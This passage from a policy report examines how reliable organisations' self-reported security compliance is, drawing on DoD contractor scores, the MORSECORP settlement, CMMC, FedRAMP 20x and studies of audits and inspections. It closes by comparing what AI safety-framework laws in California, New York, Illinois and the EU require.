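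Scores run from minus 203 to 110, so each missing requirement lowers the score by almost three points on average. A company that meets two-thirds of the requirements will score close to zero if the ones it misses are of average weight.

### What assessors found

In 2019 the DoD Office of Inspector General published an audit that the Secretary of Defense had requested. The office picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth $1 million or more and examined security at nine of them. It didn't choose the contractors at random, so the results do not give a failure rate for the industry.

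By 2023 the DoD Office of Inspector General had published five such audits, covering 29 contractors. Four of the five found contractors that did not enforce multi-factor login or strong passwords, and four found contractors that were slow to find or fix software flaws. The 2022 audit covered ten research contractors. Five did not protect sensitive data on removable media, four left unused accounts open and two had not encrypted their workstations' hard drives. At least half of the ten apparently passed on each point. But all five audits found that contracting officials had no process for checking whether contractors met the requirements.

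The department's own assessment centre examined more companies. README's *Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push* reports that the centre's director, John Ellis, said three-quarters of the 220 contractors it had assessed over three years failed to implement baseline controls. PubKGroup quotes him as saying only 25% were compliant.

That standard treats a company that lacks one control the same as a company that lacks 80. An early set of assessments by a security consultancy, described in Cybersecurity Ventures' *Reality Check*, suggests that many companies lacked a large share of the controls. None of the assessed companies was fully compliant, and on average they had implemented 39% of the controls, even though they knew about the rule and wanted to meet it. But they may have hired a consultancy because they knew they needed help.

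None of these figures shows how many contractors misreported, because a company that honestly reports a score of minus 50 will also fail an assessment. Measuring misreporting requires comparing each company's own score with one from an assessor. The department planned something close to this, a survey of companies with a variety of self-scores. But an official told Inside Defense (*Pentagon agency to conduct contractor compliance survey based on NIST standard*) that the department's assessors were not "actually going out and verifying the implementation". They would check that each company had the paperwork to support its score. Such a survey can expose a score with no supporting documents, but it can't detect that a documented control isn't being used.

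Contractors were also reluctant to let the Pentagon look at their networks because they feared that bad results would leak, David McKeown, a senior Pentagon technology official, said in 2022 (Government Executive, *Contractors’ Reluctance to Work With the Pentagon on Cybersecurity Is Leaving Vulnerabilities*). Coglianese and Lazer's case for management-based regulation relies on what companies know about their own risks, but McKeown's remark suggests that many companies would rather not share that knowledge.

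### MORSECORP: from 104 to minus 142

The self-reported score and the later assessed score are both public for one contractor, MORSECORP, which worked for the Army and the Air Force. It reported a score of 104 in January 2021, but a consultant told the company in July 2022 that its score was minus 142, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

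| | Company's own score | Consultant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 104 | −142 |
| Points lost, out of 313 | 6 | 252 |
| Share of all points lost | 2% | 81% |

The consultant found that the company had not implemented 78% of the requirements, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. That is about 86 of the 110, with an average deduction of 2.9 points. The average for all 110 is 2.8, so the missing requirements were not mainly trivial.

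MORSECORP admitted the main facts as part of its settlement. For three years, until January 2021, the month it reported a score of 104, it also lacked a consolidated written security plan for each of its systems. The case differs from ceremonial compliance as Meyer and Rowan described it, because the company lacked even the documents.

The company may have believed its score of 104 in 2021, since inexperienced staff can easily misread 110 technical requirements. It must have known the score was wrong after the outside assessment in July 2022, but it didn't correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed the company. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the settlement as the first based on a contractor's failure to update its own score after an outside assessment.

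The period in which MORSECORP admits to incomplete controls ends in February 2023, seven months after the consultant's report and a month before the subpoena. If the company had closed its gaps by then, the outside assessment improved its security well before anyone corrected the record, and the score of 104 in the database was nearly right when the subpoena arrived. The end date could instead have come from the negotiations.

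### What a false score can cost

The government pursued MORSECORP under the False Claims Act, which penalizes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money. A company's request for payment is a false claim if the company knows it hasn't met the contract's security terms. A court can award three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim, which was up to $27,018 in 2023. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds. The whistleblower in the MORSECORP case received $851,000 of the $4.6 million.

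Suppose a contractor bills the Pentagon every month for three years while knowing that its score is false. If a court put the government's loss at $200,000, the contractor would owe triple that amount, $600,000, plus up to $972,648 in penalties on the 36 bills, for a total of about $1.57 million. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) reports a survey in which contractors budgeted an average of $155,204 a year for compliance, or $465,612 over three years. A company that skipped all of that spending would come out ahead on average unless its chance of being caught was at least about 30%. The calculation leaves out legal fees, lost contracts and staff who would refuse to go along, so the real threshold is probably lower.

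The chance of getting caught making false statements about cybersecurity looks small. The Justice Department began a campaign against cybersecurity fraud in October 2021, and MORSECORP's settlement in March 2025 was its ninth, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). The Defense Department alone had 183,562 active contracts in October 2023. Nobody knows how many of them involved false statements, so we can't calculate a detection rate from the nine settlements.

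The settled cases are also a poor guide to the typical contractor. Investigations start with whistleblowers, hotline complaints, referrals and cyber incidents, which favours cases where an insider knew the truth and had a reason to report it. A small firm whose owner works out the score alone has no such insider. Whistleblowers and their lawyers also gain more from large contracts. MORSECORP's two scores were 246 points apart, out of a possible 313, so its case is probably close to the extreme. But contractors that misreport and escape notice produce no cases, so the small number of settlements is not evidence that most scores are honest.

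In November 2026 the contractors ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million, which Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026) calls the campaign's largest settlement so far. The government alleged that they lacked security plans and required controls and had not submitted accurate assessments. It did not allege a breach, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), and Foley & Lardner noted the same about MORSECORP. The government can therefore use the False Claims Act to punish a false statement about a control before anyone suffers harm, which would be useful where harm is rare and severe. But the act requires a claim for federal money, so a false safety report from an AI company with no government contract would normally be subject to any penalties in the AI laws themselves.

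### Outside assessment, planned and then suspended

After the 2019 audit the Defense Department designed a programme to check contractors before it gave them work. It established the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification in 2020 and simplified it in 2024 after companies complained about cost and complexity. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes three levels:

- Companies with only basic contract information assess themselves against 15 requirements every year.
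- Companies with controlled unclassified information must meet all 110 requirements. Some may assess themselves, but if the information is defence-related, an accredited outside firm must assess them every three years.
- Companies with the most critical information must meet 24 further requirements, and the department's own assessors check them.

Contractors at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply. At the second level, the contractor pays the firm that assesses it, which gives the firm a reason to be lenient. Researchers have studied this problem in field experiments.

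The first phase, which relied on self-assessment, began in November 2025. Outside assessments were due to become a general condition of new contracts a year later. As of December 2025 there were 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors. GAO warned that the department had not worked out what to do if these were too few.

In July 2026 the department suspended the second phase of CMMC and kept the self-assessments. *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026) attributes the suspension to "prohibitive compliance costs" that were driving innovative companies out of defence work. Officials also cited a shortage of assessors, Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek. In September the department told contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from contracts, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*.

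The head of a five-person company told a House hearing that preparing for an assessment, paying for it and making the necessary repairs would cost just under $200,000, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. The Defense Department cited estimates of $593,800 per certification for small businesses that need an outside assessment and about $388,600 for those that may assess themselves. If the two groups are otherwise alike, these figures suggest that about two-thirds of the cost would remain without the outside assessor.

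Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, defended the review by saying, "Compliance doesn't equal security." She is right, but self-assessments also measure compliance, with the same 110 requirements and on weaker evidence. The department kept the option of assessing selected companies itself. Skadden's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) argues that the suspension, if anything, increases contractors' exposure to the False Claims Act, because the government now relies mainly on their own scores.

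Contractors' confidence in those scores had already fallen. Merrill Research surveyed 302 contractors in May 2026 for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services. The average self-score had risen from 33 to 51 in a year, but only 65% were extremely or very confident that their own score was accurate, down from 89% in 2025 and 94% in 2024. The survey came two months before the suspension, when contractors still expected outside assessors in November, although Infosecurity Magazine linked these doubts to the suspension. Preparing for outside assessment plausibly led companies to examine their own claims more closely. They may also have improved their security, which would explain the higher scores.

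Some of that pressure has outlasted the rule. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports on a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, a company that carries out these assessments. In the survey, 78.2% of respondents said they were still working towards certification or already had it, and 21.9% said they had delayed or slowed down. Large contractors can still require their subcontractors to be certified, and few had told them to stop.

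The suspension also postponed what would have been the best available test of self-reporting. From November 2026, outsiders would have assessed large numbers of companies on the same 110 requirements the companies had scored themselves against. A department task force has since outlined several short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). One witness at the House hearing said the task force saw the most promise in marking sensitive information more clearly, so that fewer companies would bear the cost.

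### A signed form for software suppliers

Suppliers of commercial software had a lighter duty. From 2022, OMB required agencies to collect an attestation, the supplier's own signed statement that it followed certain secure development practices. OMB chose these practices from a NIST framework to match President Biden's 2021 cybersecurity order.

OMB's director, Vought (2026), ended the requirement in memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, and described the process as "unproven and burdensome". Vought told agencies to set their own requirements according to risk. They must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, and they may keep using the old form.

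SAFECode, an industry group that promotes secure software development, replied that it had not found the attestation especially burdensome. A supplier with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements already and have the records to prove it, and it only had to state that it followed the practices, not produce a document describing them. SAFECode mainly complained that the form covered too few of the practices in NIST's framework. It also warned that suppliers could waste effort if each agency now wrote its own form.

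This reply is a better response to the charge that the form was "burdensome" than to the charge that it was "unproven". If signing took mature companies little effort because they already followed the practices, the form can't have changed much at those companies. Any benefit would have to come from less mature suppliers, which either improved their methods so that they could sign honestly or lost federal sales because they couldn't. Those suppliers would also have carried most of the burden, and there is little about them in SAFECode's account.

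Neither Vought nor SAFECode measures the attestation's effect. A useful study would compare serious flaws in suppliers' products before and after they signed, and do the same over that period for similar products whose makers never had to sign. Someone would also need to check whether a sample of the signed statements were true. A supplier that signed without following the practices should show no improvement, which would be evidence more about enforcement than about the practices.

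Within six months of each other, OMB dropped a supplier declaration because it was unproven, and the Defense Department kept its declarations but suspended the assessments that would have tested them. Both decisions reduced the work for suppliers without adding any checking.

### Automated evidence for cloud services

FedRAMP is trying to change the kind of evidence that cloud suppliers submit to win federal approval. Its traditional process relied on long written descriptions of controls, which assessors reviewed at one point in time. According to *Automating the RMF*, which Teuscher wrote as a participant in the new approach, the 2025 pilot, FedRAMP 20x, replaced the usual list of controls with "Key Security Indicators" and asked for machine-readable evidence.

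To show that it encrypts stored data, for example, a provider would once have written a paragraph and attached a screenshot. Under 20x, it can run a program that reads the encryption setting of every storage volume from the cloud platform and records the results in a file. The program can run daily, so a volume left unencrypted one day can show up as unencrypted in the next day's file. An outside assessor checks the provider's method. FedRAMP aims to automate the validation of at least 80% of the 20x requirements, according to *FedRAMP 20X* (2026) by the software vendor Telos, which leaves up to a fifth for people to check.

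The early results concern speed and feasibility. FedRAMP (2025) announced that 26 cloud providers had joined the first phase, more than the number of services its former approval board had processed in its last four years. That compares applications received with applications processed. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that it finished reviewing only 13 of the 26. FedRAMP says it received 14 qualifying submissions in the second phase, approved a first group of up to three in March 2026 and had approved six more by late April. It also concluded that providers could build the automated checks into their existing tools.

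Federal approvals of cloud services sped up, but the 20x pilot was not the main reason. GSA (2025) reported that by July 2025 FedRAMP had issued 114 authorisations that fiscal year, more than double the previous year's total, and that only four came through 20x. These counts show that providers can produce the new evidence and that FedRAMP can process it. Finding out whether the approved services are harder to break into would take penetration tests or breach records for services approved under each system.

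Automated evidence should narrow the gap between documented controls and those in operation, because a program reads the setting directly instead of relying on someone's description of it. It is less useful for showing that a control is effective. The EPA's email tool was switched on when it let three of four test messages through, so a program that read only its on/off setting would have reported no problem.

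A provider's program can also miss systems that are not in its inventory. It might check 980 storage volumes, find them all encrypted and report 100%. If another 20 unencrypted volumes sit in an old account that nobody added to the inventory, the true figure is 98%, and an attacker needs only one of those 20. The State Department's scans had a similar gap in coverage. The provider also writes the program, so an assessor who reviews its output without looking for missing systems will not find the error.

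Some controls depend on what people do, such as whether staff investigate an alarm. A program can check that the alarm went off and that someone closed the ticket, but it cannot easily check whether that person investigated. The multitask model would predict that providers put more effort into the controls that a program can check and less into the others, unless assessors test the others directly.

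## Statistical studies and field experiments on compliance, audits and inspections

Testing one company's controls can show whether they work, but not whether a reporting system reduces harm across hundreds of organisations. To learn that, researchers need to know how well each organisation complied and what went wrong there. A few security studies have both kinds of data, but in all of them the organisations chose how fully to comply, so the careful ones may differ from the careless ones in ways nobody measured. Stronger evidence comes from pollution control and workplace safety, where factories were assigned a new kind of auditor at random and workplaces were randomly selected for inspection.

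### Inspectors' scores and federal incidents

Only one study seems to have compared agencies' FISMA scores with their security incidents. *Security Breaches in the U.S. Federal Government* (Pang and Tanriverdi, 2017) used the annual FISMA reports on 24 large agencies for fiscal 2012 to 2015. Inspectors general assessed each agency on 91 metrics, and the reports gave it a score out of 100. The score mixed written controls, such as documenting procedures for configuring systems, with operating ones, such as closing accounts that were no longer needed. Scores averaged 74, and the lowest was 19.

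Pang and Tanriverdi compared each agency with itself in other years, after adjusting for changes that affected all agencies at once. This partly addresses the inconsistency in inspector general ratings raised in GAO's *OMB Should Update Inspector General Reporting Guidance to Increase Rating Consistency* (2022), because an inspector general who is strict every year does not distort the comparison. An inspector general who becomes stricter over time would still distort it.

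For all incidents together, each extra point on the score was associated with 0.8% fewer incidents, so a rise of 10 points would go with about 8% fewer. This estimate is shaky because it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level and applies to a hypothetical agency that spends nothing on new computer systems. Pang and Tanriverdi let the effect of the score vary with that spending, which averaged 23% of agencies' technology budgets. They report the change in the effect per percentage point of spending as 0.000, but a value of 0.0004 would also round to 0.000. At the average agency, that value would cancel the whole benefit, since 0.0004 × 23 is slightly more than 0.008.

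Results for particular kinds of incident are firmer but differ in direction. For lost, stolen or confiscated equipment, each extra point in an agency's score was associated with roughly 3% fewer incidents if the agency's spending on new systems was average. For policy violations, such as emailing personal data without encryption, a higher score was associated with slightly more incidents. Better detection may explain the difference, since an unencrypted email is counted only if somebody is looking for it, while people tend to notice a missing laptop however well the agency is run.

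The incidents were also mostly minor. The average agency reported 1,964 a year, of which 594 involved printed material. In fiscal 2015, agencies across the whole government reported 77,183 incidents. The next year, OMB let agencies leave out incidents that had no effect on their operations, and the count dropped to 30,899. If the underlying number stayed the same, about 60% of the incidents in the earlier count had no such effect. A study of these counts therefore provides little evidence about the rare theft of millions of records.

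Four years is also a short period for a model with so many variables, and some of its other results are hard to believe. For example, it predicts that an agency would have 69% fewer incidents if its staff became slightly more spread out, by a tenth of the scale from one state to the whole country. Higher security spending was associated with more incidents in the main model but fewer in an alternative version designed for count data.

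As a check that did not depend on agencies' own reporting, Pang and Tanriverdi used breaches that the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse had gathered from the media, law enforcement and other sources. Higher scores were associated with fewer of these breaches too, at least among agencies that spent little on new systems. But the average agency had only about one such breach every three years, and several row labels in the tables for this analysis appear to be misplaced.

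The most consistent finding is that incidents fell when agencies spent a larger share of their technology budgets on new systems. A one-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with about 5% fewer incidents, or 5.6% in the accepted version of the paper, *Strategic Roles of IT Modernization and Cloud Migration in Reducing Cybersecurity Risks* (September 2021). Agencies that replace old systems may be better managed in other ways, so this does not prove that replacement alone reduces incidents. The evidence linking higher FISMA scores to fewer incidents is much weaker. The accepted version's abstract does not mention the inspectors' scores, and it would be a mistake to cite the 2017 paper as showing that good ratings prevent breaches.

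### Hospitals that buy security tools

Hospitals provide a far larger sample. US law requires them to protect patients' data but gives them considerable freedom to choose the technology. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017), Angst, Block and colleagues matched 938 data breaches between 2005 and 2013 to a database that covered 5,882 hospitals by its last year. To measure investment, they counted the security technologies, such as encryption and intrusion detection, that each hospital had in service.

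Angst and colleagues expected hospitals with more security technologies to have fewer breaches and found the opposite. Hospitals that had been breached might have bought more of these technologies afterwards, but the result hardly changed when the researchers varied which came first. They suggest that advanced security attracts hackers or signals that a hospital has more worth stealing. Hospitals with more security technologies may also detect more of their breaches.

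The authors then asked whether the average hid two kinds of hospital. In a *substantive* adopter, staff build the new technology into their daily work. A *symbolic* adopter acquires it mainly to look responsible. No database records which is which, so Angst and colleagues used a growth mixture model, a statistical method that looks for groups following different paths over time. It proceeds in two steps:

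1. From each hospital's breach history, the model estimates the probability that the hospital belongs to one of two groups, each with its own trend in breaches.
2. A second calculation finds which characteristics of hospitals predict membership.

The yearly risk of a breach stayed roughly flat after 2006 in one group of hospitals but climbed in the other, where the predicted risk was 38 percentage points higher by 2013. Hospitals in the second group were more likely to be small, old, for-profit or faith-based, and to belong to small hospital systems. Angst and colleagues called this group symbolic adopters because they had predicted that symbolic adopters would have these traits. They had also predicted that teaching hospitals would be symbolic adopters, but most were in the first group.

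This is the best-known statistical evidence that ceremonial security leads to breaches, but the argument is partly circular. The model formed the groups from breach histories, so one group was bound to have the worse history. Nobody visited the hospitals to see whether staff used the tools. A small, old hospital might have adopted its technology sincerely but lacked the staff to run it.

The group with rising risk must also be small. Only 121 hospitals, about 2%, had a breach in 2013, so if the model's predictions fit that total, a group whose risk is 38 percentage points higher can contain at most about 5% of hospitals. For-profit hospitals' odds of being in this group were about 83 times those of similar non-profit hospitals, an extremely large ratio for a single trait.

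The way the authors counted breaches may have contributed. When a hospital system suffered a breach, they recorded one at every member hospital, reasoning that most hospitals use a patient index covering the whole system, so one event could appear many times. With this rule they found 515 hospitals with at least one breach between 2005 and 2010, while an earlier study using the same sources found 234.

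Even in the substantive group, Angst and colleagues found that more technology was not associated with fewer breaches over time, only that it was not associated with a significant rise. Their study is consistent with the idea that buying a control achieves little unless people use it, but it cannot distinguish symbolic adoption from staff shortages, bad luck or the counting rule.

The earlier study, *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014), compared security investments that hospitals made before a breach (proactive) with those they made in response to one (reactive). The sample was 2,386 US hospitals over five years, according to *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* (Johnson, 2013). Proactive investment was associated with lower rates of security failure than reactive investment, and it was more cost-effective.

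The main problem with this comparison is selection. Hospitals that invest reactively have already had a breach, and the weakness that let the first attacker in may still be there. Hospitals that invest early may have better managers, who would have fewer breaches whatever their budget.

Kwon and Johnson found that outside pressure reduced the effect of proactive investment, and concluded that voluntary investments did more than involuntary ones. Symbolic compliance with the law would produce this pattern, but so would a law that reached less skilled hospitals because the enthusiasts had already bought the tools. Mandates could still reduce risk under either explanation. If a tool halves the risk of a breach at a hospital that chose it and cuts the risk by a quarter at one that was required to have it, the second hospital benefits less but is still safer than it would have been without the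 tool.

Complying with rules and preventing breaches are different outcomes, though one can affect the other. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) modelled how the two influence each other in 243 hospitals and found that security resources affected compliance and breach prevention differently.

### Paying auditors to tell the truth

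*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with no equivalent in federal security, run by economists and the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. It studied a scheme in which factories with a high potential to pollute hired and paid private auditors to measure their emissions. Defence contractors would also have paid their own assessors under the outside assessments that the Pentagon suspended in July 2026.

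The Gujarat scheme's rules included strong safeguards. Each audit team needed four qualified members and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. But everyone the researchers spoke to agreed that the reports were unreliable. Auditors and factories said a report could be bought for $200 to $300, which was often less than the cost of taking the measurements. Some auditors evidently skipped the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

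The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues chose half of them at random for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency measured the same pollutants again at a random sample of factories, without warning and usually within a few weeks.
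- In the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on how closely their readings matched these re-checks.

The remaining factories kept the old system. Towards the end of the second year, the technical agencies also took unannounced readings at a random sample of these factories, so Duflo and colleagues could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

Under the old system, 29% of audits reported a reading within the legal limit when the re-check found it above. Many of these false passes were just under the limit. For example, a report might give 97 units for a factory that exceeded a limit of 100. Under the new system, the rate of false passes was roughly 6%, which is 23 percentage points, or about 80%, lower.

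Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully when the factory was not paying them. Dishonest or incompetent auditors therefore cannot fully explain why the old system failed.

Factories under the new system also became cleaner. A separate survey about six months after the last audit found that their average pollution had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of the usual spread of readings). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity, and kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

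Re-checks can matter even when they are infrequent. Auditors knew that each report had a 20% chance of being re-checked, so a single false report would usually go unchecked. But if each factory's chance is independent, an auditor who falsifies the reports for all 15 of a team's factories has only about a 3.5% chance (0.8^15) of avoiding every re-check.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They offer some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy improved reports further in the second year. A government that copied only the random assignment, perhaps because it is the cheapest part, might not get the same result. Duflo and colleagues also caution that their findings may not hold in other sectors or countries.

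### What a random inspection does

Inspections can change an organisation without improving its reports. Measuring that effect is difficult because regulators tend to send inspectors where something has gone wrong. Suppose a workplace averages five injuries a year, has nine in an unlucky year and is inspected because of it. The next year it has five again. Injuries have fallen by 44%, but they might have fallen as much without the inspection. An analyst who compared inspected workplaces with all others might wrongly conclude that inspections cause injuries, because the inspected workplaces tend to have had more injuries already.

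California's workplace safety agency selects some of its inspections at random, which avoids both errors. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the agency picked at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers detected no effect on employment, wages, sales or credit ratings.

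The effect of an inspection depends on how many injuries would have happened without it. The sample consisted of single-plant firms, according to Harvard's summary of the same title (2012), and a large company with its own safety department might gain less. The comparison also doesn't measure deterrence. Firms in both groups knew that an inspector might come, so the 9% reduction is the effect of an actual visit on top of that threat. If the threat alone makes firms more careful, the inspection programme prevents more injuries than the comparison shows.

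The experiment shows that fewer people get hurt at a workplace after an official inspects it. It does not measure the effect of a duty to file reports, since firms in both groups had the same formal duties. The nearest equivalents to these inspections in federal security are CISA's scans and the inspectors' own technical tests, and nobody has assigned either at random.

### Checking reports against monitors, and promises against conduct

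Two observational studies of American factories deal more directly with self-reporting. The Toxics Release Inventory requires factories to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared trends in these reports with trends in concentrations measured by government air monitors. Large drops in reported emissions did not always come with similar drops in measured concentrations.

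That is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove the reports were false, because a monitor also picks up chemicals from traffic and from businesses that do not have to report, and wind may carry a factory's emissions away from the monitor. So De Marchi and Hamilton also tested the reported numbers against Benford's law, which says that in many sets of figures ranging from very small to very large, the first digit is *d* with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*). About 30% of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. People who invent or guess figures seldom reproduce this pattern.

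Reports on lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not fit the expected pattern of first digits. The mismatch suggests inaccurate reporting, although honest rounding or a shared formula for estimating emissions can also cause it. An auditor could sensibly use such a test to choose which factories to visit, but not which to fine.

A Benford's law test would be of little use on most FISMA figures. The share of systems with encryption can't exceed 100%, and maturity levels run only from 1 to 5, so neither should follow the law even if every agency reports honestly. Incident counts are more suitable, because they ranged from 3 to 11,263 in Pang and Tanriverdi's data. But with 24 agencies, only about one count a year should start with a 9, far too few to reveal invented numbers.

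In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied which industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act kept their promises to regulate themselves from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, or if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

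Facilities chose whether to commit, so those that did so freely may have been the ones that meant it. The result on threats resembles Kwon and Johnson's finding that involuntary investment does less. It need not conflict with the Gujarat experiment, where the factories facing the worst penalties improved most, because Gujarat's regulator punished high pollution readings, while Short and Toffel studied threats that preceded a promise. A threatened company can make a promise it doesn't intend to keep, but it is harder to avoid a penalty for high readings without cutting pollution, provided the readings are reported honestly.

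### How the designs compare

| Study | Question | Comparison group | Finding | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and Tanriverdi | Do agencies with better inspector scores have fewer incidents? | The same agencies in other years | Weak and mixed link to scores | Four years of agencies' own incident counts |
| Angst and colleagues | Do security tools work only where adoption is substantive? | Hospitals with a different trend in breaches | Risk rose steeply in the group labelled symbolic | Breach histories defined the groups |
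| Kwon and Johnson | Is investment before a breach better than investment after one? | Hospitals that invested reactively | Fewer failures with proactive investment | Hospitals chose when to invest |
| Duflo and colleagues | Do independent pay and re-checks make auditors truthful? | Factories picked at random to keep the old system | 80% fewer false passes; lower pollution | Four changes tested as one package |
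| Levine and colleagues | Do inspections reduce injuries? | Similar eligible workplaces not picked for a random inspection | 9% fewer injuries | Omits deterrence; single-plant firms in one state |
| De Marchi and Hamilton | Are self-reported emissions accurate? | Air monitors and expected first digits | Some reported falls missing at monitors | Other pollution sources; rounding |
| Short and Toffel | When do companies keep promises to regulate themselves? | Facilities under lighter surveillance or explicit threats | More follow-through under close surveillance | Facilities chose whether to promise |

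The two randomised designs give the clearest results, and both involve site visits by someone independent. The security studies are closer to the subject but count only breaches that somebody noticed and reported. Journals also tend to favour studies that find an effect, which may bias the whole collection.

### From chimneys to attackers

Some parts of the Gujarat result may carry over to security better than others. One reason to expect it to carry over is that an auditor has the same incentive to please a paying client whether that client owns a dye works or a missile-parts company. The factories could also act strategically, by shopping around for an auditor who would report an acceptable number. And a false pass can be detected before it leads to a disaster, since a second assessor can check within weeks whether a company that claimed multi-factor login has it switched on.

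A sceptic can reply that pollution is unusually easy to re-check. Two competent laboratories sampling the same chimney should get similar readings, so a large gap points to an error or a lie. But if two skilled teams each spend a week attacking the same network, they may find different weaknesses, so one team's clean report could be honest even if the other team finds flaws. If regulators cut the pay of every tester who missed something, testers might pad their reports with trivial flaws.

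Partial fixes also reduce pollution more predictably than they reduce break-ins. If a factory with ten equally dirty chimneys fixes eight, its pollution falls by 80%. If an agency with ten unlocked ways into its network fixes eight, the benefit depends on the attacker. One who tries a single entry point at random and leaves now gets in 20% of the time instead of always, but one who tries five different ones gets in 78% of the time. Attackers can learn, too, and look for the entry points that inspectors missed.

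These objections weaken the results on harm more than the results on auditors. Assigning auditors at random, paying them centrally and re-checking their work should reduce false statements about any control whose state a second assessor can confirm, such as whether a known flaw is open or a departed employee's account is closed. These measures should narrow what Bromley and Powell call the gap between policy and practice. They would help less with controls that run exactly as described and still fail against a clever attacker, because the difficulty there is knowing what to test. There is no good reason to expect major breaches to fall as pollution did, or as injuries did by 9%.

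A trial that measured breaches directly would be nearly impossible. About 2% of hospitals in the data used by Angst and colleagues had a recorded breach in a given year. Suppose random security inspections cut that rate to 1.82%, the same 9% reduction that inspections produced in injuries. Researchers would need about 90,000 hospitals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year at the usual significance level, but the database never held more than 5,882. No sample would be large enough for harms that have not yet happened, which include the worst ones that AI frameworks address.

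Simulated attacks would make a trial feasible because they succeed often enough for researchers to compare success rates. If inspections reduced the testers' success rate from 40% to 30%, about 350 organisations in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The federal government has too few agencies for this, but researchers could instead randomise inspections among the 6,218 systems that the large civilian agencies reported in 2022. However, systems often share networks, so repairing an inspected system could also protect one in the comparison group, and the trial would then underestimate the effect of inspections.

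## What AI safety-framework laws require and what published frameworks contain

Trials on that scale aren't possible for AI, because the new laws cover very few companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* says the experts who drafted the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the EU's strictest rules. Evidence on AI frameworks will have to come from close study of a few developers, and the laws largely determine what those developers must document and whom they must give access.

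### Four laws side by side

The three American state laws share most of their wording. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. In 2026, New York rewrote its RAISE Act to match SB 53 closely, and Illinois passed SB 315 in July. All three regulate "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They address catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

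The EU's AI Act instead places duties directly on providers of models with "systemic risk", who may rely on the code of practice to show that they meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show the European Commission another adequate way of complying, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*.

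| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Providers of systemic-risk models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they publish | Framework; report on each new model | Same | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary |
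| What the authority receives | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; incidents within 15 days | Same summaries; incidents within 72 hours; owners and contacts | Same as New York | Full framework and model reports; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| Must practice match the document? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for signatories |
| Who checks | No routine outside check | No routine outside check | Independent auditor, every year | The EU's AI Office; outside evaluators, unless the provider can justify going without |
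| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

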